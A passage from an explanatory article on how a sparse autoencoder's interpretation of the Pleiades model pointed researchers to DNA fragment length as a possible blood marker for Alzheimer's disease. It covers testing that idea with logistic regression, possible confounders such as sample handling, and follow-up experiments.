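Following a black box with a simple model has an advantage regardless of this gap. The logistic regression predicts the patients' diagnoses, and its accuracy on new people doesn't depend on whether the sparse autoencoder described Pleiades correctly. If the description had been wrong, the regression would probably have failed, and the researchers would have lost only the time it took to fit. The explanation only had to suggest something worth testing, and it made fragment length a higher priority to test than methylation. Researchers might have tried fragment length anyway, since it already helps to detect cancer.

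The simple model's coefficients and splits can still be misread. Goodfire says that fragment length may reflect the disease or may be correlated with a confounder, and that only experiments can establish a mechanism. Sample handling is one possible confounder. If a blood sample stands too long before processing, white blood cells break open and release long pieces of DNA, which lowers the share of short fragments. To reduce such differences, the researchers ranked each person's measurements instead of using absolute values, but this may not remove them if handling affects some regions more than others.

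Fragment length has a physical meaning that an experiment could use. DNA in a cell winds around spools of protein, and one spool with its connecting stretch holds about 167 bases. The internal numbers of Pleiades changed distinctively around that length, which biologists already knew to be important. Several of the 11 features measure fragments shorter than the 147 bases wound around the spool itself, which suggests that the DNA of people with Alzheimer's disease is packed or cut differently. Researchers could process blood from patients and healthy people under identical conditions to see whether the difference remains. They could then damage brain or immune cells in the laboratory and measure the fragments the cells release.
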